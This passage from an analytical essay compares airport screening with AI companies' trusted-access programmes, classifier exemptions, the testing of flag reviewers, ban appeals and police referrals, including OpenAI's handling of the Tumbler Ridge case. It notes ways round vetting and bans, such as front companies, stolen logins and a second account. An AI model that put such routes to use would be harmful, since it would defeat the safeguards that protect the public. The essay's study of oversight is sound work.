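
| Who uses the lighter lane | Share of attackers in that lane | Share of all attackers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 80% |
| Passengers with good vetting | 5% | 84% |
| Passengers with weak vetting | 20% | 80% |
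| 40% of passengers, chosen at random | 40% | 75% |

The rates are invented, but the last row shows why "low-risk passengers" is a misleading description. Almost every passenger is harmless, so even a lane filled at random would carry almost no attackers, yet it would still make the checkpoint worse. If Managed Inclusion had sent 40% of passengers to a lane like this one, its dogs and officers would have had to keep out more than half of the attackers who would have entered it under random selection.

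The formula also depends on what the airport does with the time it saves. If it cuts staff or only shortens the queues, E stays equal to S and the lighter lane can't improve detection, though it may still be worthwhile for the convenience.

Several premises therefore have to hold, and each has a counterpart in AI.

| Premise | Failure at an airport | Failure at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting keeps most attackers out | A risk score overlooks a conviction | A front company has genuine registration papers |
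| The person who turns up is the person who passed | A traveller uses someone else's identity | A thief logs in with an employee's password |
| The person has not changed since | A vetted traveller joins a violent group | A vetted tester starts selling stolen data |
| Nobody can count on the exemption | Staff skip the random checks | Nobody reviews the activity of vetted accounts |
| The saving benefits security elsewhere | The airport only cuts staff | The company loosens its safeguards for everyone else too |

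Adversaries may probe any exemption to learn how predictable it is, and the usual response is to fully check some exempted people at random. The disciplined TSA staff had been skipping checks of this kind.

The last premise applies differently to AI. Classifiers run automatically, so exempting a security tester frees hardly any effort for watching other people. The benefit is indirect, because a company with a separate route for professionals has less reason to loosen the safeguards for the general public when professionals complain.

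Advance clearance also makes thorough vetting practical. Nobody could spend two weeks on a single flag, but two weeks is reasonable for vetting a team of 75 testers if each would otherwise meet ten false flags per week, because approving the team spares them about 39,000 a year. The effect of a wrong approval is multiplied in the same way, since it can release every later request that the looser safeguards permit.

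### Anthropic's access programme for cybersecurity

Until 6 October 2026, Anthropic's programme for security professionals offered a single level of access to certain Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three tiers that replaced it, which also include the Mythos models. Anthropic added Mythos 5.2 in November.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
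|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, writing exploits | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
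| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Vetting is stricter at higher tiers. Every applicant must verify their identity or business and describe their work. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access also needs proof in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE system, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. For Specialized Access, it reviews every applicant in depth with the US government.

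This combines written criteria with discretion, because an applicant who meets the criteria may still be refused. Most of the evidence shows that a firm exists and is competent. Like a record of bug bounties, it shows much less about what the firm will do next.

Anthropic deals with stolen identities more firmly. The higher tiers require a login that resists phishing, which is the theft of passwords through fake messages and websites. From 15 December, Defense Access will also require this and will stop accepting API keys, the codes that let software use a model without anyone logging in. In Anthropic's developer console, access stays off until the settings meet the requirements. For other controls, such as background checks on staff, Anthropic relies on the organisation's own statement that it carries them out.

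Anthropic vets the organisation, and the organisation chooses most of the users. An administrator can add users after approval without applying again, so the group can grow for years without anyone making a new decision about it. With Defense Access on a Team plan, every user in the organisation gets the looser safeguards, including any who do no security work.

The higher tiers guard against this better. Administrators may add only members of the team named in the application. In the console, an organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in every workspace until it is back under. An automatic cap is harder to erode than a manager's judgement because nobody has to refuse a colleague.

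Project Glasswing gave selected organisations earlier access to Mythos. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that these organisations move to Specialized Access, the top tier, without a new approval for current models. Their original vetting may have been just as strict, and cutting off defenders during a new review would have had its own risks. But an exemption becomes harder to justify as it ages, and these organisations have the widest one.

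### What stays in place, and who is left out

Even the highest tier leaves some safeguards on. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, the mass destruction of data and any request that states a malicious intent, though few attackers will state theirs. Approval also covers only cybersecurity, so a vetted penetration tester who asks about biological viruses still faces the biology classifier. PreCheck status, by contrast, relaxed several checks at once. If the vetting turns out to be wrong, an exemption does less damage when it is limited to the field the vetting examined.

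By default, an approved firm may work only on its own systems, and it needs separate approval to serve clients. In an approved managed service, the firm's staff operate the model, and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed.

Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data, and the programme requires human review of automated safety flags by default. But an organisation that already has an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos can use the programme for internal work without retention. Until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards become available, blocking is looser for such a customer and there is no stored record to search for patterns of misuse. Each exemption may be reasonable alone, but together they remove two protections that would otherwise compensate for each other.

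Anthropic says it may turn an organisation away if it can't verify who the organisation is, if the organisation's main business isn't defensive work, or if a government could compel the organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. Individuals can't get the higher tiers, so an independent researcher who develops exploits for legitimate tests has to join an organisation or use a more restricted model.

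Applicants who fail can try again after seven days, preferably with better evidence, so they need to know what was wrong. Passenger Terminal Today reports that the US customs agency, which runs the Global Entry scheme for travellers, had stopped telling people it rejected how to find out the specific reasons, because someone had accidentally removed the instructions when updating the letter. Rejection can do more harm to a security firm, which may lose clients to a competitor with a better model, than to a traveller, who mostly loses time in a queue.

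OpenAI ties vetting more directly to individual flags by prompting the owners of accounts with suspicious activity to apply for trusted access. This is a sensible response to a flag that nobody can resolve from the text. An honest security tester has good reason to apply, while an attacker may not want to answer questions. But a refusal is weak evidence of misuse, since many honest people dislike handing over a passport.

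### Access programmes for biology

Exemptions for biologists began on a small scale. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic described manually vetting some users before giving them models without the usual blocks on output. It checked whether their organisations were legitimate, whether they complied with its policies and how well they protected information. Anthropic (2026) told applicants for its rare-disease research grants in July 2026 that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions.

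The Life Sciences Verification Program made this more formal. It gives researchers access to Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development, and leaves all other safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced the program's first participants in August. In September, Anthropic still expected to open enrolment soon, and offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The looser rules do not apply to Fable's general users.

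OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety, security and intended use of the model. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and monitors for abuse. A researcher at a small laboratory without a contract is excluded, even if the project is good.

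Both companies relax their limits for vetted biologists but do not remove them. The earlier cost formula helps show how far to relax them. If dangerous requests are a tenth as common among vetted users, a classifier should block a request only on about ten times as much evidence. But a trained virologist with a laboratory could do far more with a dangerous answer than most people. If a miss is also ten times as bad, the two changes cancel out and give no reason to loosen the classifier. Probably the best argument for an exemption is that blocking a virologist does more harm than blocking a curious member of the public, because the virologist's work may lead to a treatment.

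Vetting is weakest when the institution itself is the danger. The Soviet Biopreparat programme had real laboratories, trained staff and government support, so it would have done well on a test of organisational legitimacy. Working with the US government, as Anthropic does, may help to identify such programmes abroad. It also gives one government influence over which foreign scientists can use the model, and a laboratory in a poor country may find it hard to prove its good standing to American officials.

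The graduate student with the virus culture will probably need a university or a supervisor to apply. A reviewer who sees a flag on the student's account before then would have almost no reason to find it suspicious that someone with a real vaccine project isn't in the access programme. Most people outside the programme are harmless users who never applied. If 10% of harmless biology users and 1% of attackers had passed the vetting, not having passed it would multiply the odds of danger by only 1.1 (99% divided by 90%).

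## How to find out whether an override was right

A reviewer who clears a flag seldom learns whether the decision was right, because even if the user was dangerous, usually nothing happens that anyone can trace back to the AI company. Most of the feedback comes from people who lost something because a reviewer upheld a flag.

| Decision | If the user is harmless | If the user is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
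| Clear the flag | Nobody notices | Investigators may find the conversation after an attack |
| Uphold the flag | The user may complain | The user may also complain, and claim to be harmless |

In the earlier queue of 5,090 flags, 90 are correct. The reviewer who clears 98% of the false flags and half of the correct ones leaves about 100 harmless users blocked and lets 45 dangerous requests through. If a quarter of the blocked users complain and one dangerous request in 200 ever comes to light, the manager receives 25 complaints and has about an 80% chance of hearing of no attack. On this record the reviewer looks too strict. If the manager asks for more clearances, complaints will fall, which will look like an improvement.

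Bail judges have the opposite problem. If a released defendant commits a crime, it appears in the records, but nobody can find out whether a detained defendant would have been safe to release. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's own decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. An organisation needs some cases whose right answer it knows in advance, because counting the visible mistakes more carefully doesn't solve this problem.

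### Fictional threats in real bags

Airports create cases with known answers using threat image projection. During a shift, the software picks an X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other threat from a library and merges it into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. It chooses the position and angle of the threat and has to match its colours and edges to the rest of the scan. The screener inspects the image as usual and decides whether the bag is suspicious. Whether the screener finds or misses the threat, a message then reveals that it was fictional, and the system adds the result to the screener's hit rate.

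Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that at many airports, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before they return to the job. Threat image projection also gives screeners feedback that they almost never get from real threats, and it makes threats more common, which should weaken the prevalence effect.

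All of this depends on the fictional threats looking real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 fictional threat images from the airport's own machines, with at least 12 screeners rating each image. By their average ratings, 24% of the images had a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a bomb that floated at an odd angle. In 26%, the threat was somewhere no attacker would put it, such as on top of a small purse. Overall, 34% had at least one of these problems. The share was 65% when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it had used a bag.

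Unrealistic threats should be easier to find, so the recorded hit rate probably overstates how well screeners would find real ones. But unrealistic threats raise the hit rate by at most about six percentage points. The average hit rate at the airport was 88%. Even if screeners found all of the unrealistic threats, which made up 34% of the total, they must also have found about 82% of the realistic ones, since (0.88 − 0.34) / 0.66 ≈ 0.82.

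Familiarity may also make the fictional threats easier to detect than a real bomb, which would be new to screeners. Over a year, the airport had projected each fictional threat about 376 times on average, so experienced screeners could have learned to recognise some of them. The raters rarely see real bombs, so they may not have known which details were wrong.

The hit rate is more useful for comparing screeners. Screeners who find more of the fictional threats also do better on a separate certification test. But a hit rate means little on its own, so a manager also needs to know how many ordinary bags each screener sends to be searched.

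### Undercover testers

Threat image projection tests only the person at the screen. The US government also sends undercover testers through checkpoints with mock explosives and weapons, which tests the machines, hand searches and procedures together. In 2015, ABC News reported that testers from the Department of Homeland Security's Inspector General had got through in 67 of 70 attempts. Secondary searches can also end in a wrong clearance. In one case, an alarm went off and an officer searched the tester but missed a fake explosive taped to the tester's back.

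ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80% for another round of tests in 2017. Screening may have improved, or the testers may have hidden things differently. The government classifies the detailed results, so both figures came from unnamed sources, and later rounds have no comparable public figure.

These failure rates don't measure how often an ordinary smuggler would succeed. The testers may have known the checkpoint's weaknesses better than most attackers do, and 70 attempts cannot represent every airport and hiding place. The tests also don't measure false alarms. Still, screeners at one airport found 88% of projected threats, while checkpoints elsewhere stopped 4% of undercover testers. The countries and tasks differ, but part of the gap probably comes from who designs the test. An image library contains threats the airport has already thought of, while a tester looks for whatever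 the checkpoint handles badly.

Weaknesses found by covert tests can remain unfixed. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2019 that since 2015 the TSA had entered nine vulnerabilities from these tests into its formal process for fixing them, but had formally resolved none by September 2018.

### Known answers for AI reviewers

An AI company could insert invented cases into its reviewers' queue in the same way, and in one respect this would be easier than at an airport. Checkpoint screeners can often see the real bag, so the software has to add the threat to that bag's image. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that experts can instead prepare the whole image beforehand and check it for flaws, but only where screeners can't compare the image with the bag. Reviewers of AI use never see the user, so a company could prepare a complete conversation, with an account history, and have specialists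 check that it looks real.

To test overrides, these cases would need to carry a flag, since the aim is to learn which flags a reviewer wrongly clears. The set would also have to include flagged requests known to be harmless, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by upholding every flag. And the company would have to make sure that nobody bans a real person or calls the police because of an invented case.

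The hard part of designing the test is simulating context. If reviewers may clear a biology flag after a supervisor confirms the project, the test needs someone to play the supervisor and take their calls. In some cases, that person should play an accomplice of the attacker. A text-only test would measure how well reviewers read rather than how well they check claims.

A company could also borrow covert testing from baggage screening. Testers might apply for trusted access using a front company's documents, or appeal a test account's ban with a plausible story about a vaccine project. This would test the whole clearance process, including the staff who check documents. The testers should not be the people who wrote the criteria, because those people are likely to think of tricks the criteria already cover.

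The lower the error rate a company needs to establish, the more test cases it needs. Twenty dangerous test cases are enough to distinguish a reviewer who releases half of the dangerous requests from one who releases 5%, because the first would make about ten mistakes and the second about one. In the earlier example of rare disasters, however, a reviewer was worth having only if they released no more than about one dangerous request in 180. If a reviewer makes no mistakes in n test cases, the usual rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that their true error rate is below 3/n. Showing that a reviewer meets the standard would therefore take about 540 dangerous test cases without a mistake. If these made up 2% of the queue, the reviewer would have to work through 27,000 cases. A company could establish such a low rate for a team by pooling its reviewers' results, but could hardly do so for each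 reviewer separately.

An alternative is to have a second reviewer recheck a random sample of clearances. In the example at the start of this section, 45 of the 4,945 cleared flags were dangerous. A sample of 200 would contain about two of them, with a 16% chance of containing none. The second reviewer might also make the same mistakes as the first. Rechecks are still worth doing because they use real cases, but finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence that the other clearances were right.

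Some test cases with known answers already exist. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic (2026) sent 12,614 reports of child abuse images that matched the digital fingerprints of known material, and 2,018 reports of new images that a classifier had found. Running the classifier on the known images would show how many of them it catches. It would probably catch a smaller share of new images, because the known ones may be more like its training data.

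Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish how often its reviewers catch planted cases. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained staff assess a flagged account in context, including the surrounding conversation and patterns over time, because automated systems may not fully capture intent, but it gives no figure for how often the staff are right. The overview of Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes several classifiers that run at once to detect different harms, but gives no error rate for the people who review their flags. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* refers to human oversight "designed to mitigate erroneous or disproportionate outcomes", which describes an aim rather than a result.

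### What appeals can reveal

Appeals provide more public data, but only about people the company has banned. Anthropic published counts for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and has done so for each half-year since.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
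| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The figures for July to December 2025 are compatible with very different error rates. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, Anthropic made 1,700 mistakes, or about one in 850 bans. If mistakes were as common among people who did not appeal as among those who did, it made about 47,000, or one in 31. The true figure may lie between these, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal. But many harmless users may have switched to a competitor instead of appealing. For the first half of 2026, the same assumptions give 42,000 and 1.2 million mistakes.

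Even these calculations assume that Anthropic decided every appeal correctly. Reviewers may have lifted some justified bans because the user told a convincing story, and upheld some mistaken bans because an honest user had no way to prove their case.

The rise in successful appeals is also hard to interpret. Bans increased about eightfold between the last two periods, while reversals increased about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, become more willing to reverse bans, or banned more people for reasons that are easy to disprove, such as being in an unsupported country. Bans from earlier periods may not be comparable either, because the August 2025 edition mentions only breaches of the usage policy as grounds for a ban, while the editions from January 2026 add breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions.

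Anthropic could learn more by following the 42,000 accounts it restored. If it later banned many of them again for serious misuse, its reviewers were clearing too many. If it banned them about as often as ordinary accounts, most of the reversals were probably right. The comparison would be rough, because restored users may behave better for a while and reviewers may watch them more closely. But it would provide evidence about wrong clearances, which the appeal figures do not. Those figures also omit flags that a reviewer cleared before any ban, because those users had nothing to appeal.

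### A safeguard that users could not see

Users can appeal only if they know that a safeguard has affected their request. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard against requests aimed at developing advanced language models. Fable notifies users when its cybersecurity and biology classifiers switch them to another model, but Anthropic disclosed in the 319-page system card that this safeguard would limit the model's effectiveness without notifying them.

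AI researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic changed the policy within days. Users would now see when a flagged request fell back to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026) that the safeguard remained. Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to build competing AI systems, and the company also wants to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. Anthropic said the restrictions did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine learning work.

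Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument for secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, with "very few false positives", because nobody knows exactly what it catches. For the same reason, airports don't announce which bags will contain a fictional threat. Anthropic concluded that it had made the wrong tradeoff and apologised.

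The claim about false positives would have been hard to check while the safeguard was hidden, because a researcher who received a poor answer would probably have blamed the model or the question. Anthropic's staff could have reviewed a sample of the flags, but the company would not have received the complaints that reveal mistakes its staff don't recognise. A hidden safeguard also does more damage to a harmless user than a visible fallback does, because a user who doesn't know that a weaker model wrote the answer may rely on it in later work instead of checking it or going elsewhere.

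If a company needed to keep a safeguard secret for a time, it could show the flags to an outside auditor and notify affected users later. This would be a weaker check than immediate notice, because a user who learns of a flag after two months can't recover the lost work. But it would still let harmless users object, without giving an attacker instant feedback on each attempt.

### A correct clearance that failed to stop the police

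In October 2025, police in Maryland handcuffed a 16-year-old student after a school's gun detection software mistook a bag of crisps for a firearm. According to Underhill's *AI Misfire* (2025), human reviewers checked the alert and found no threat, but the principal missed the update and contacted the school's police officer, who called the local force. The student said that about eight police cars arrived and officers got out with guns pointed.

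Omnilert, which supplied the software, said that the system had operated as designed and that its human verification had worked. This is right in the narrow sense that the reviewers correctly recognised the object in the image as harmless. If Omnilert measured only its reviewers' decisions, it would count this case as a success. A company that wants to know whether its overrides work should follow each case until the alarm has no further effect.

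The principal evidently learned of the alert but not of the clearance. At the school, unlike at an airport checkpoint, a warning could go out before the review was finished. This makes sense because a real gunman could kill several people while a reviewer examines the picture. But a system that sends warnings early has to cancel them just as reliably. It could require recipients to confirm that they have seen the cancellation, or show the alert's current status to anyone who tries to call the police.

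The same failure could happen at an AI company whose classifier automatically suspends an account or alerts a customer's security team. Suppose a reviewer later clears the flag on an employee's account, but the employee's manager has already seen the alert and the account stays closed. The record would show a correct clearance even though it didn't help the employee.

### The account that OpenAI banned but did not report

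In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenes of gun violence over several days. Reviewers looked at the account, and OpenAI banned it for breaking the usage policy but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the same user carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in western Canada. Canadian police said the 18-year-old had killed eight people, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

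The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the case and some urged senior managers to contact the police. The managers decided against it. OpenAI's threshold at the time was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, and the company said the account did not meet it.

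The reviewers partly overrode the flag. They upheld the ban but decided not to refer the case to the police. The second decision led to the attack, or at least failed to prevent it, but the staff had to judge without knowing what would happen, so the attack doesn't by itself show that they decided badly. People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In a 1988 study by the psychologists Baron and Hershey, people rated the same medical decision as worse when they learned that the patient had died.

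Suppose 1,000 accounts look as worrying as this one, and one of the users will carry out an attack. A policy of reporting nobody would be right about 999 of them. If a police visit would stop the attack half the time, reporting everyone would lead to 2,000 visits for each attack prevented. Many people would accept that, although the case of the student in Maryland shows that a visit by armed police can be dangerous. If only one such user in 100,000 will attack, the number rises to 200,000. OpenAI should have reported the account if the true rate was closer to one in 1,000, and perhaps not if it was closer to one in 100,000. The attack is a single observation, so it provides little evidence for either rate over the other.

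It is also unclear what a report would have achieved. Newsday notes that the attacker already had a history of mental health contacts with the police. A report from OpenAI might have persuaded officers to act, or they might only have added it to their records.

O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company would report the same account under its current rules. OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon and a date. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. By this explanation, the reviewers may have applied the old criteria correctly, but those criteria required too much evidence. In that case, more training or stricter supervision would not have changed the decision.

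O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine the criteria "several months ago". The letter is dated 26 February, 16 days after the attack, so the revision apparently began before the attack. Yet OpenAI contacted the police about this user only after the shooting. A new rule normally applies to new flags, and closed cases stay closed unless someone reopens them. A company that lowers its threshold should therefore review the cases the old threshold excluded, starting with those on which staff disagreed.

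The Canadian government asked for much the same thing. Osman reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026) that the minister wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it to the police. The result could show how many earlier clearances the new criteria would reverse, but not how many were mistakes, since most of those users have presumably not attacked anyone.

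OpenAI could test the June decision more fairly by hiding the outcome. It could mix the attacker's file with 99 others that looked similar at the time and ask experts who don't recognise the case which ones they would report. If they chose the attacker's file and four others, the file contained warning signs that the reviewers missed. If they chose 60 files, the attacker's would probably be among them, but only because the experts were willing to report most people. If they didn't choose the attacker's file, it would be hard to justify blaming the reviewers.

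After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had got around the ban by using a second ChatGPT account, despite a system meant to detect banned users who return. A ban also ends the conversations that might have revealed a more definite plan, so a company that bans a user without telling anyone may lose sight of the danger.

### More than 200 police referrals

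OpenAI has since disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, and said they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". According to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), the company did not give the number for any earlier quarter, the countries involved, the share of cases with a specific target, the number of arrests or charges, or how many users and conversations the referrals came from.

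OpenAI linked to two news reports as support. By Rijo's account, one is about a Brazilian farmer who allegedly used ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing a young son and attacking the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and left on 13 August with an electronic tag. That puts the arrest around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the third quarter began. The case therefore isn't one of the 200, though it may be a good example of the practice.

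The farmer denies guilt through a lawyer, who argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the police had less context than OpenAI's reviewers. The replies could show whether ChatGPT was helping to write a story or repeatedly refusing to help with a plan. A referral leaves the decision to the police, who can visit and question the user when OpenAI cannot, but they need the whole conversation to judge it.

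The 200 referrals could have come from a good policy or a bad one. If half concerned real plots, OpenAI probably should have made more. If only two did, 198 people may have faced a police investigation over fiction or anger. To judge the threshold, a reader would need to know what the police found in each case and how many accounts OpenAI's staff examined closely but decided not to report. Nobody outside the company knows anything about those unreported accounts, which matter more for finding mistakes like the one in June 2025.

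Police findings would not settle every case either. When officers visit someone and no attack follows, they may have prevented one, or there may never have been a plan. Evidence such as a weapon, a written plan or a confession can show which is true in some cases. For the rest, the best available method might be to compare similar accounts just above and just below OpenAI's threshold, though attacks are so rare that finding a difference could take many years.

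OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting early in 2027 with one on July to December 2026. Rijo notes that OpenAI has promised "relevant data" and anonymised examples, but has not committed to publishing referrals by country, bans or the number of chats that its systems end automatically. It already publishes comparable counts for the requests it receives from governments. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 requests for account details without conversation content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026.

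The automatic endings will need a separate check. Constantin explains in *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. A crime novelist whose chats keep ending will notice and can complain, but a user who plans an attack in calmer language will not set off the system, and will not appear in the new report unless OpenAI tests for such cases.
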